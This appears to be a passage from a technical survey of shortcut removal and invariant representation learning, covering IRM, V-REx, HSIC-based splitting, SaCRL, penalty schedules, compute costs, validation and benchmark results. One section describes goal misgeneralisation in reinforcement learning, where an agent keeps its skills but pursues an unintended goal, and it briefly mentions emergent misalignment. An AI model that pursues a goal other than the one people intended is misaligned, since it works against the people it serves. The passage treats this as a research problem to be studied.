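Yao and colleagues also tested whether the change between environments has to be a real intervention. They simulated a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, and gave z₂ a new distribution while generating z₃ from z₂'s old values. This makes no causal sense, because changing a cause should change its effect. They used an MMD penalty to keep the representation's distribution the same before and after the change. The representation explained 86% of the variance in z₁ and 87% in z₃, but only about 7% in z₂. A change in distribution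 was enough to separate the variables. Finding the causal relations among them generally requires further causal assumptions.

The test on real data used videos of ants in groups of three to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. People had labelled only a minority of the videos. A classifier trained by ERM gave an estimate whose bias was as large as the true effect. With V-REx at λ = 100, the average bias fell to 20% of the effect, though much stronger penalties made the results worse.

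### Splitting a representation in two

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, train a network whose representation has a relevant half and a shortcut half, and penalise dependence between the two. They first ask when this is necessary, and reduce the possible causal diagrams to three:

| Diagram | Example | Is ERM enough? |
|---|---|---|
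| relevant → Y → shortcut | Vaccination affects the spread of a disease, which affects how many people cough | No |
| relevant ← Y → shortcut | A disease causes a stable symptom and a cough whose frequency varies with the season | No |
| Y ← relevant → shortcut | Severity of illness affects both readmission to hospital and length of stay | Yes, for bounded features |

In the readmission example, length of stay adds nothing to the prediction once severity is known, so a model trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) doesn't need it. But Ahuja and colleagues showed that ERM may still give such a shortcut some weight, and the model can then fail when the shortcut takes new values.

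In the other two diagrams, the shortcut contains information about the label that the relevant feature lacks, so ERM uses it. But the two features are connected only through the label and the environment. Among examples that share both, they are independent:

relevant ⊥ shortcut | Y, environment

The attribute penalties use a similar condition, but they need a record of the shortcut. Salaudeen and Koyejo have the network learn the shortcut as well. With Φᵣ for the relevant half and Φₛ for the shortcut half, training minimises the average over environments of

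Rᵉ(w∘Φᵣ) + Rᵉ(wₑ∘(Φᵣ, Φₛ)) + λ · HSIC(Φᵣ, Φₛ | Y)

The predictor w uses only the relevant half and is the same in every environment. Each wₑ uses both halves and is specific to one environment, which encourages the two halves together to keep everything that helps predict the label. Without the wₑ term, Φₛ could be a constant, which is independent of everything.

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence between the halves. It is the squared MMD between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. The software calculates it separately for each class and averages the results. After training, only Φᵣ and w make predictions.

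A simulation with the same structure as the earlier three-variable example and two training environments shows the intended effect. ERM gave the relevant feature a weight of 0.29 and the shortcut 0.71, and IRM gave almost the same weights. The split representation gave the relevant feature 1.01 and the shortcut 0.06.

However, independence is symmetric, so the penalty does not determine which half is relevant. If the two halves swapped contents, the second and third terms of the loss would stay the same, but the first would fall because the shortcut is the better predictor in training. The shortcut's mean squared error in this simulation is 0.01 in one environment and 0.04 in the other, compared with 0.0625 for the relevant feature. Of the two perfect splits, the wrong one therefore has the lower loss, so training must have reached the right one for another reason, perhaps the starting point.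 Adding an IRM penalty on w would help to favour the right split, since the best coefficient for the shortcut differs between the environments.

### How well the split works on images

Salaudeen and Koyejo held out each environment in turn. These are the accuracies in the worst one, with settings chosen using only data from the training environments:

| Method | Coloured digits | Drawings and photographs | Camera-trap animals |
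|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 31.2% | 35.1% |
| IRM | 9.9% | 30.3% | 32.6% |
| Group DRO | 9.9% | 37.7% | 39.9% |
| Split representation | 45.1% | 62.3% | 40.4% |

Much of the gap on the coloured digits comes from how each method's settings were chosen. Choosing them by accuracy on the training environments favours models that use colour, but with the split representation they can also be chosen by how independent the two halves are. When every method's settings were chosen on data from the test environment, worst-case accuracy was 65.7% for the split representation and 62.0% for IRM.

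The drawings and photographs come from PACS, a dataset of objects in several artistic styles, here reduced to two classes. Style predicted the class in two of the environments, but in opposite directions. The split representation's accuracy was similar in all three environments, between 62% and 65%, but not far above guessing. ERM scored 97.6% on the photographs.

The camera-trap images fit the diagram in which ERM should be enough. With settings chosen on test data, ERM did have the higher average, 52.9% compared with 51.2%.

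There is better evidence that the halves held different information. On digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% of the time, the predictor for that environment scored 79.9% and the predictor for the environment with reversed colours scored 20.1%, almost exactly what colour alone would give. The shared predictor did not follow this pattern. Removing the environment-specific predictors cut worst-case accuracy from 45.1% to 27.7%.

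In *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Causal Representation Learning*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) create paired views of text without collecting data from a second environment. They compute a representation of each text before and after fine-tuning, then learn a function that gives similar outputs for both while keeping as much information as possible. They treat its output as the causal part and combine it with features of shorter passages to adjust for hidden confounding.

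In one test, ordinary fine-tuning fell from 93% to 49% when the shortcut's distribution changed, while the proposed method scored 58%. The method assumes that fine-tuning changes only the spurious part of the representation. But a model may well encode whether a review came from Amazon or Yelp both before and after fine-tuning, and that shortcut would then survive.

### Choosing the condition during training

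Salaudeen and Koyejo's penalty is the same for both of the diagrams in which ERM fails. Other penalties depend on the diagram, and a developer may not know which one is right. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method, SaCRL, that chooses among three conditions while it trains. With φ for the representation and E for the environment, they are

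- φ ⊥ E | Y, for anti-causal tasks
- Y ⊥ E | φ, for causal tasks where a hidden confounder acts through the relevant features
- φ ⊥ E, for causal tasks where a hidden confounder affects both the label and the shortcut

SaCRL again uses HSIC to measure how badly the representation violates each condition, and weights condition k in proportion to exp(−βVₖ), where Vₖ is the violation. If the violations are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.20, the weights are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30 at β = 1, but 0.99, 0.01 and almost 0 at β = 50. Training starts with a small β and raises it, so that one condition doesn't get nearly all the weight before the representation is informative. The loss is the average risk in the worst half of the environments plus λ times a soft minimum of the violations.

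The reasoning is that a representation can meet the right condition and still predict well, but must discard useful information to meet a wrong one. Behnam and Wang prove that, with enough data, the method finds the right structure if one of the three structures is correct, the environment acts through hidden confounders, and the environments differ enough to make every wrong condition fail. The result identifies the type of causal diagram but not the latent variables.

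On synthetic data, SaCRL chose the right structure at least 95% of the time with 5,000 examples. In a test with 2,000 examples, it was right 71.5% of the time with two environments and 89% with three. On five benchmarks based on published causal networks, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

The results on coloured digits are harder to interpret. When the link between colour and label was reversed, SaCRL scored 45.2%, against 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. Guessing would score 50%, so the model still relied on colour. Behnam and Wang treat the task as anti-causal and say IRM scored low because it enforced the wrong condition, but Salaudeen and Koyejo assign the same dataset to a causal diagram.

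The data can't settle this disagreement, because the digit's shape meets all three conditions. Its distribution and its relation to the label are the same in both training environments. Colour also meets the third condition, since about half the images are red in each environment. A penalty that enforces only the third condition can therefore be close to zero for a model that uses only colour.

On three standard image benchmarks, SaCRL's average accuracy was 2.1 to 4.4 points higher than ERM's. In these experiments, Behnam and Wang kept the pre-trained image network frozen and chose λ by accuracy on the test environments. They fine-tuned the whole network on only one split, where SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. On PACS, none of the three conditions held exactly in any split, so the chosen structure was only the closest match.

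### The argument about goal misgeneralisation

An agent that learns from rewards can also pick up a shortcut, and may then pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, which they define as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, it might still avoid obstacles skilfully but go to the wrong place.

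Causal representation learning could prevent such failures, according to a 2023 argument. Suppose the target is at the right-hand end of nearly every training level. "Reach the target" and "go right" then earn almost the same reward. An agent that represents the two as separate variables, and knows which one people care about, could still pursue the target when it is somewhere else. The agent could also ask for demonstrations in levels designed to separate the two, and keep track of its uncertainty until it saw them. The proposal applies causal models only to human preferences, not to everything the agent knows.

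The argument has several stated limits. The techniques are immature and may cost too much, and finding causal relations is hard even among known variables. If the target is at the right-hand end of every level, no method can use that data to distinguish the goal of reaching the target from the goal of reaching the right-hand end. An agent may also represent human preferences correctly without acting on them. Progress on such methods might do more to increase AI systems' capabilities than to make them safe.

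Yao and colleagues' results make the proposal somewhat easier to carry out, because the levels that separate the two goals would not have to be true interventions on a single variable, as long as they changed the target's position and left the relevant variables alone. The image experiments are less encouraging. The coloured digits have only two latent variables that matter, yet Salaudeen and Koyejo's method and SaCRL both scored below chance when the colours were reversed, unless Salaudeen and Koyejo chose the settings on test data. These experiments also trained classifiers, so they don't show whether an agent would act on a correctly represented goal. Latent-variable reward models come closer to the proposal, because they are meant to represent what people want.

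Recovering all the latent variables may not be necessary. Concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment using only the directions for the unwanted concepts, which should be much easier to find than every variable behind human preferences.

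## Setting the penalty strength and counting the compute

A λ that works for one dataset can be useless for another, and its effect also depends on when it comes in. Krueger and colleagues found that IRM and V-REx were both sensitive to their settings, especially the schedule for λ. A typical training run goes like this:

1. At every update, draw a batch of the same size from each environment, or from each group if the penalty concerns a labelled attribute.
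2. Start with λ at zero or a small value.
3. Once the network predicts the label reasonably well, raise λ to its full value.
4. From then on, divide the total loss by λ.

Each environment needs its own batch because the penalty requires an estimate for each one, and a batch from the pooled data might contain hardly any scans from a small hospital.

### Why λ starts low and then rises

If λ is large from the start, training can get stuck at a constant prediction. Suppose Y equals X plus noise in every environment, X has variance 1, the predictor is βX and the loss is half the squared error. Apart from a constant, the IRMv1 objective averaged over environments is

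½(1 − β)² + λβ²(1 − β)²

The task loss and the penalty are both zero at the right answer, β = 1. But the penalty is also zero at β = 0, where the model ignores X, and it is positive in between. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* derives a penalty of this form for environments that may differ. With λ = 100, training that starts near zero stops at β = 0.005, where the gradients of the task loss and the penalty cancel. Any λ above 4 creates a stopping point like this. If λ rises only after β has passed 0.5, training continues to β = 1.

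Raising λ too late fails because the penalty is already small once a network has memorised its training examples. Krueger and colleagues found that training with ERM alone eventually brought both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties close to zero on the coloured digits.

The best time to raise λ was between these two points, after about 100 passes through the data. The network had learned colour within a few passes, reaching 85% accuracy in training and 15% in the test. Its accuracy on grey images kept improving after that, so it was still learning about shape. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising λ when the gap between accuracy on the training examples and on held-out examples of the same kind starts to widen. Developers can measure this gap without shifted data. The rule comes from the coloured digits alone, and Krueger and colleagues say it needs testing on another task.

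Other papers have introduced the penalty at a fixed point in training. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduced a large penalty after 190 of 1,000 steps. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) did so at epoch 500, in runs of 1,000 or 1,500 epochs, and its final penalty weights ranged from 100 for yearbook portraits to 100,000 for house prices. Krueger and colleagues used a weight of only 0.1 on a set of photographs and drawings.

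Dividing the loss by λ leaves the best solution unchanged but prevents a sudden jump in the size of the updates. Arjovsky and colleagues do the equivalent in their sample code by scaling the error down rather than the penalty up. Krueger and colleagues instead lower the learning rate in proportion. Adam, a common training algorithm, scales each update using a running average of recent gradient sizes. This average takes time to adjust, so with Adam's usual settings, a sudden large increase in the gradients can make updates more than six times too big.

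A low penalty doesn't show that training has worked. If the network has collapsed, its predictions barely vary and its loss matches that of a constant prediction, which is 0.69 for a yes-or-no task with balanced classes. This means λ was too large or rose too early. If the penalty is near zero and training accuracy is high, the network may have memorised the data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* reports that IRMv1's penalty approached zero in the last 50 epochs on the coloured digits, but its test accuracy was lower than two modified versions achieved with higher penalties. It helps to record the penalty during an ERM run too. If it ends up just as low there, adding it to the loss probably made little difference.

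### Squaring a noisy gradient

Squaring a gradient estimated from a small batch inflates IRMv1's penalty. If g is the true gradient, ĝ its estimate from n examples and σ² the variance of the gradients of individual examples, then

average of ĝ² = g² + σ²/n

The extra term can be large enough to change which model has the lowest objective. For the classifier that uses only shape on the coloured digits, g is zero and σ² is about 0.23. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark, whose default values for small networks are a batch size of 64 and λ = 100. With these values, squaring the batch gradient would add about 0.35 per environment to the objective, raising the shape classifier's total from 1.12 to 1.83. A model that always answers "50%" has no extra term, because its gradient is zero for every example, so its total stays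 at 1.39, below the shape classifier's biased total.

To remove the bias, Arjovsky and colleagues' code splits each shuffled batch into two halves, A and B, and multiplies their gradients. Because the sampling errors in the halves are independent,

average of ĝ_A × ĝ_B = g × g = g²

The product is sometimes negative, which is harmless because only its average matters, but it is noisy. With 64 examples, its standard deviation for the shape classifier is about 0.007 in each environment, almost as large as the true penalty on the colour classifier (0.0075). Larger batches reduce this noise.

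V-REx has a similar bias because it squares differences between noisy risks, but the Right-Reason penalty avoids it by squaring each example's sensitivity before averaging.

### When a penalty suppresses relevant features

Hong and colleagues studied how penalties on the size of a model's weights affect relevant features. They divided a linear model's inputs into *known concepts*, *unknown concepts* and shortcuts. Known concepts are features that someone has established as causes of the output. Unknown concepts are also relevant, but nobody has labelled them, so the model has no information that separates them from shortcuts.

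They compared four penalties. L1 adds up the absolute weights and L2 the squared weights, and both exclude the weights on known concepts. EYE combines the two to favour known concepts. Causal effect regularisation, in its simplified form for linear models, penalises each weight in inverse proportion to the feature's estimated effect.

For example, suppose a relevant feature U and a shortcut S each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and Y equals U. Without a penalty, the model gives U a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0. An L2 penalty with λ = 1 changes these to 0.37 and 0.28, because spreading the weight over two similar features makes the sum of squares smaller. Making the penalty on S a thousand times as strong as the penalty on U reduces the weight on S to almost zero, but the weight on U is then 0.50, half its value without a penalty.

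Hong and colleagues state that an L2 penalty can't increase a shortcut's weight, which this example contradicts. Their proof shows shrinkage for certain combinations of weights, but not for each weight separately. Their own experiments also show L2 increasing reliance on the shortcut. In one, they varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unknown concept in the training data, then made the shortcut random in the test. These are some of the mean squared errors in the test:

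| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

The training error was almost zero in every case, so it could not be used to detect poor performance. At the highest correlation, L2 and EYE did much worse than no penalty.

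The results in the last column are less impressive than they look because Hong and colleagues set the effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, to test the penalty separately from estimation errors. Kumar and colleagues' estimates for attributes with no effect reached 0.70 when a cause was hidden, so a real application could do much worse.

All four penalties worked in a linear model when the shortcut was related only to known concepts. The model could get the same information from those concepts, which L1 and L2 leave unpenalised. Only causal effect regularisation worked when the shortcut was a combination of unknown concepts, or the output plus noise. With the combination of unknown concepts, L1 put all the weight on the shortcut because one weight could replace two.

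For a shortcut S = δ₁C + δ₂U, where C is a known concept, U an unknown one and both coefficients are positive, an L1 penalty on all three weights removes the shortcut if δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. One unit of weight on S replaces δ₁ units on C and δ₂ units on U, so using S lowers the penalty when the sum is above 1. Standardising every variable to variance 1 does not generally make the sum exactly 1, although Hong and colleagues argue that it does. If C and U are independent and contribute equally, each coefficient is 0.71 and the sum is 1.41.

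In neural networks, the penalties on the first layer failed even in the easy case, possibly because a later layer can amplify a signal that the first layer has shrunk.

They also varied the penalty's strength on three real datasets. On coloured digits, raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the test AUC by nearly 0.9. On MNLI's sentence pairs, strengths above 0.01 reduced reliance on negation words but made predictions worse. The third dataset, intensive-care records, had ten artificial shortcuts built from the length of stay, which the model had to predict. These shortcuts were hard to remove at any strength. On the digits and sentence pairs, every method except causal effect regularisation pushed the weights on unknown concepts towards zero while leaving some weight on the shortcuts.

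These results come from penalties on weights, so they don't transfer directly to IRM or MMD. But they show that a developer has to check whether the model still uses the relevant features, for example by measuring accuracy on data where the shortcut carries no information.

### Compute per training step

An ordinary training step consists of a forward pass through the network and a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation.

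For a yes-or-no task, the inner gradient in IRMv1's penalty is the average of (p − y)z. Software can compute this from the logits like any other loss, so training needs only one ordinary backward pass, not a gradient of a gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues' code does differentiate twice, but the first differentiation goes only through the loss and the dummy classifier. V-REx also adds almost no compute, because it needs only the risks.

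The Right-Reason penalty takes more computation. The software first backpropagates from the output to the chosen activations, then differentiates the result with respect to the head's weights. This roughly doubles the computation for the head and requires memory for the intermediate values of both passes. Freezing the earlier layers reduces the total because they then need no backward pass. If the images also don't change between epochs, the software can compute their activations once and store them. Dreyer and colleagues' random signs reduce computation too, since each example needs one inner gradient instead of one for each class.

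MMD compares every pair of examples in a batch. A batch of 64 has 2,016 pairs, and comparing them takes little compute next to running a large image network. It is harder to get enough examples of each attribute value. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a random batch of 64 contains about three of its members, and about one batch in six contains fewer than two, so it has no pair from that group. Drawing a fixed number from each group solves this, but the task loss then needs weights to restore the original proportions.

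Memory matters more for conditional distance correlation. With a batch of 1,024, the direct version stores about a billion numbers, or 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Kavak and colleagues' version uses a table that grows with the square of the batch size and takes about 4 megabytes for the same batch.

### The cost of the search

Finding good settings can take far more computation than the penalty itself. Suppose a penalty doubles the computation in a training run. One run then uses as much computation as two ERM runs, so the penalty adds the equivalent of one ERM run. Trying 20 settings uses as much as 40 ERM runs, so the search adds another 38. ERM needs some tuning too, but it has no λ or penalty schedule.

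Research comparisons require even more training runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and each test environment, and repeated everything three times. For a dataset with four environments, they trained 240 networks per method. In total, they trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets.

Few groups have enough compute for the full search. *PGrad* (2023) tried two settings instead of 20, which gives 24 networks for four environments. *Moment Alignment* (2025), on matching gradients and curvature between environments, tried five, and its experiments still took about ten days on four graphics processors. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) also says the full search takes too much compute, partly because its method adds three hyperparameters. Trying three values of each would make a grid search 27 times as large.

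A small search can easily miss the settings that work. In Krueger and colleagues' hardest version of the coloured digits, only 2% of random settings got V-REx above chance. Twenty random trials would include at least one of these settings about a third of the time, and raising that probability to 95% would take about 150 trials.

If λ is zero for the first half of training, that half is the same for every final value of λ, so one run can supply the starting point for all of them. Trying 20 values then takes as much compute as 10.5 full runs instead of 20.

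### Validation data in which the shortcut fails

The search also needs a criterion for choosing the best model. If the validation data resemble the coloured-digit training data, colour predicts the label ten percentage points more accurately than shape, so choosing λ by validation accuracy favours a value too small to have any effect. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the same problem and notes that models that did well in validation often did badly in the test.

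Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing the settings. These are average accuracies on the coloured digits, with each of the three environments serving in turn as the test:

| Validation data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

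IRM was clearly better than ERM only when the validation data came from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a fair way to compare methods, because the test environment is supposed to be unseen. *Moment Alignment* replies that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without trying it on at least a little data from where it will be used. A developer who can collect such data should use some of it to choose λ and keep the rest for the final test.

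The range of values searched can also decide the outcome. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* chose λ using data from the training environments, but tried only four values, all between 10,000 and 100,000. Even the smallest was a strong penalty, so the search included nothing close to ERM.

A developer who has no data from the new setting but knows the shortcut's value for each validation example can measure accuracy separately on the examples that fit the shortcut and those that don't, then average the two. In a validation set of 1,000 coloured digits, colour agrees with the label in about 850 and disagrees in about 150. A model that uses only colour gets 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%, while one that uses only shape gets 75% on both. Only the validation examples need to be annotated with the shortcut's value, which costs less than annotating the training set. The average has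 a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the best-scoring of 20 equally good models would look three or four points better than it is.

If only the environments are recorded, the developer can set aside the one that differs most from the rest and use it to choose λ. Arjovsky and colleagues did this in their linear simulations, using the most variable of three environments. IRM needs at least two others to train on, so this doesn't work for the coloured digits, where setting aside one environment for testing and one for validation leaves only one.

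Settings can also come from a related dataset. Krueger and colleagues tuned λ on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, and used the same value on PACS. This works only if the two datasets need a similar penalty strength, which is hard to know in advance.

The developer also has to decide what to optimise, since the strongest penalty may not give the best accuracy. In Grunenwald and colleagues' tests on film reviews, for instance, raising λ from 10 to 100 reduced reliance on actors' names but lowered OOD accuracy.

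If none of these options is available, the developer can choose the largest λ that keeps ordinary validation accuracy within a set margin of ERM's. The margin is a guess at how much of ERM's accuracy comes from the shortcut. On the coloured digits it would have to be at least ten points, because a more cautious margin of five would rule out the model that uses only shape.

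## Testing whether the model generalises better

A successful penalty often lowers accuracy on data like the training data, because the shortcut it discourages still predicts the label there. Its benefit appears only on data where the shortcut is absent, much weaker or reversed.

A test can show a benefit from removing a shortcut only if the shortcut is less reliable in the test than the relevant feature. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses a classifier with two inputs, a relevant feature and a shortcut. Suppose the relevant feature agrees with the label in 77.5% of examples in both training and test, while the shortcut agrees in 90% of the training examples. Li proves that logistic regression with weight decay then follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree, so its accuracy equals the share of examples in which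 the shortcut is right. If that share is 85% in the test, the model scores 85%, and a model that used only the relevant feature would do worse, at 77.5%. If the share is 35%, the model scores 35%, and the model that used only the relevant feature would do better, still at 77.5%.

Using a shortcut does not always cause errors. When the relevant feature always agrees with the label, Li's regression still gives the shortcut some weight, but it makes no mistakes even if the shortcut reverses.

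### Groups and baselines

Overall accuracy can hide complete failure on some groups of images. Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a network trained to judge whether a small red square was dark or bright, using images whose background brightness matched the answer 98% of the time. The network scored 97.5% on validation images of the same kind, but its average over the four combinations of square and background was only 49.7%, and it scored 0% on the worst combination. The two combinations that broke the pattern made up only 2% of the images, so they hardly affected overall accuracy.

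A fair test measures accuracy separately for each group. Worst-group accuracy shows the largest failure but is noisy when that group is small. Average group accuracy counts every group equally and is a little less noisy.

The ERM baseline needs the same pre-trained network, data, number of trials and criterion for choosing among trials as the penalised model. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that better benchmark scores may come from stronger pre-training rather than better fine-tuning methods. The comparison should also include simple corrections such as reweighting the data, which accounted for about half of the improvement over ERM in Makar and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

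### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Two methods that use group labels are the usual rivals to a penalty. *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over f:  max over groups g of R_g(f)

where R_g is the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm updates the model on all the groups at each step and gives more weight to those with a history of high loss, which is more stable than training on the worst group alone. Unlike V-REx, Group DRO gains nothing from making an easy group worse. It also has no penalty on the shortcut itself, so the model may keep using the shortcut as long as every group does well.

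A large network can memorise a small group, which brings that group's training loss close to zero without improving accuracy on new examples. Group DRO therefore needs strong weight decay or early stopping. Developers can also add C/√n_g to the loss of a group with n_g examples, where they choose the constant C. With C = 1, this adds 0.05 for a group of 392 examples and 0.35 for a group of eight, so training concentrates more on the small group.

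*Last-layer retraining*, or deep feature reweighting, starts from a network trained by empirical risk minimisation. The developer assembles a dataset with equal numbers from every group, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains the last layer on this dataset. The method assumes that the network has learned the relevant features but that its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. It works best on data that the network has not already fitted, and the smallest group limits the size of the balanced dataset.

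### DomainBed and WILDS

IRM showed no consistent gain over a well-tuned ERM in the first large comparisons. DomainBed, the benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, evaluated all methods under the same protocol, and the version published in 2021 covered 14 algorithms on seven image datasets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most of the gains in earlier papers came from inconsistent evaluation, not better algorithms.

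WILDS, also from 2021, extended the comparison to ten real-world datasets, including satellite images and tissue slides. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on these datasets either.

More recent figures for PACS, one of DomainBed's datasets, fit the same pattern. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives averages over four tests, each on a style of picture missing from the training data. ERM averages 83.8%, IRM 81.1%, an MMD penalty 81.4% and Fishr 85.5%. IRM falls furthest behind ERM on sketches, where it scores 71.1% to ERM's 77.1%, and is level with it on photographs.

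### Benchmarks in which the shortcut still works

These benchmarks mostly test something other than shortcut removal. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that DomainBed's datasets, apart from the coloured digits, were not designed around shortcuts. The satellite images in WILDS show different proportions of land uses inside and outside Africa, but the test images are mainly just several years newer than the training images and do not reverse a link that held in training. Waterbirds contains a known shortcut, but its test data have no new environment.

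Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many popular benchmarks, the models that are most accurate on familiar data are also the most accurate on the shifted data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Researchers have often taken this to mean that shortcuts do little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that the pattern, like ERM's frequent wins, arises because the shortcut does not change in a harmful way in the shifted data.

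By Li's figures, the model that uses the shortcut scores 90% on familiar data, and the one that uses the relevant feature scores 77.5%. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time in the test, the ranking stays the same, so accuracy on familiar data is a good guide to which model will do better. If it is right 35% of the time, the ranking reverses. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly requires a useful benchmark to reverse the shortcut's link with the label or make it sufficiently noisy.

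Average accuracy on a shifted dataset can also hide the harmful cases it contains. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search the shifted data for coherent subsets in which accuracy on the line breaks down. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes one of their examples, in which chest X-ray models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest.

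The objection explains how ERM can win on these benchmarks, but doesn't establish that IRM would win on better ones. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did reverse artificial shortcuts. Methods designed to generalise to new environments beat ERM significantly only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they did far worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

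### IRM on text with reversed shortcuts

Grunenwald and colleagues gave IRM a more favourable test. They used a frozen copy of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to turn each text into 768 numbers. They trained only a linear layer on those numbers, so ERM and IRM adjusted the same weights.

The three tasks were to predict whether readers had found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. Each dataset had between 87,000 and 128,000 texts. The researchers gave each task the three kinds of shortcut described earlier, making nine settings:

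- *The label causes the shortcut.* An inserted marker word agreed with the label more often in one training environment than in the other.
- *A hidden cause affects both.* A hidden variable changed some of the labels, and the marker revealed that variable 99% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- *Selection creates the link.* They kept mainly examples that fitted a pattern, such as helpful reviews with four or five stars, or long descriptions of romances and short ones of thrillers.

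In the test, the marker was always misleading, or every example broke the pattern. These are the accuracies there, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews: ERM / IRM | News: ERM / IRM | Films: ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden cause | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

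In all nine settings, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored 6.9 to 58.1 points above the baseline on data unlike the training data, but 2.2 to 11.7 points below it on data like the training data. IRM often started to discard the shortcut even when its strength differed only slightly between the two environments, and larger differences tended to help more.

The size of the gains depends partly on deliberate label noise. For the marker caused by the label, Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels so that the text itself would not dominate. They also tried other noise levels while searching for a good λ. With no flipped labels, ERM scored 80.7% on the news articles with this marker and IRM scored 73.3% at the chosen λ of 100. With 25% flipped, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%. This fits Li's model, in which a shortcut does little harm when the relevant features are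 reliable enough.

The results for the hidden cause are less reliable. In the same search, ERM beat IRM on this kind of shortcut in all three datasets, at every noise level and every λ, although the paper describes IRM as consistently better. On news with 20% noise, ERM scored 81.4% in the search but 24.4% in the main results. Grunenwald and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

They also tested a link found in real text, between gender and profession in short online biographies. Each task paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, such as physician and nurse. The researchers resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test environment had the typical gender for their profession. They again flipped a quarter of the training labels.

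Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for those with dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), where ERM has plenty of other clues in the text. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, still below chance. In a single run with six professions, ERM scored 70.6% without any penalty, compared with about 17% for guessing.

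The hardest test used names that already meant something to the language model. Grunenwald and colleagues put an actor's name into 5% of the film reviews, Morgan Freeman for positive ones and Adam Sandler for negative ones. The name fitted the review every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. They then tested each review without an inserted name, with the fitting name and with the misleading one:

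| Model | No name | Fitting name | Misleading name | All test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

With λ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. A misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, down from 18.6. With λ = 100, the drop shrank to 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell as well. The 4.9 is an average of two opposite effects. A misleading name lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 points on positive ones, so the model had started to use the name in reverse.

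The researchers froze the language model in all these experiments, so the results don't show how IRM behaves when training can change every layer. They chose λ = 100 for the nine main settings based on OOD accuracy, which a developer without shifted data could not do. The suitable value also varied widely, from about 10 for the actors' names to the 1,000 they used for the biographies. They did not compare IRM with Group DRO or last-layer retraining.

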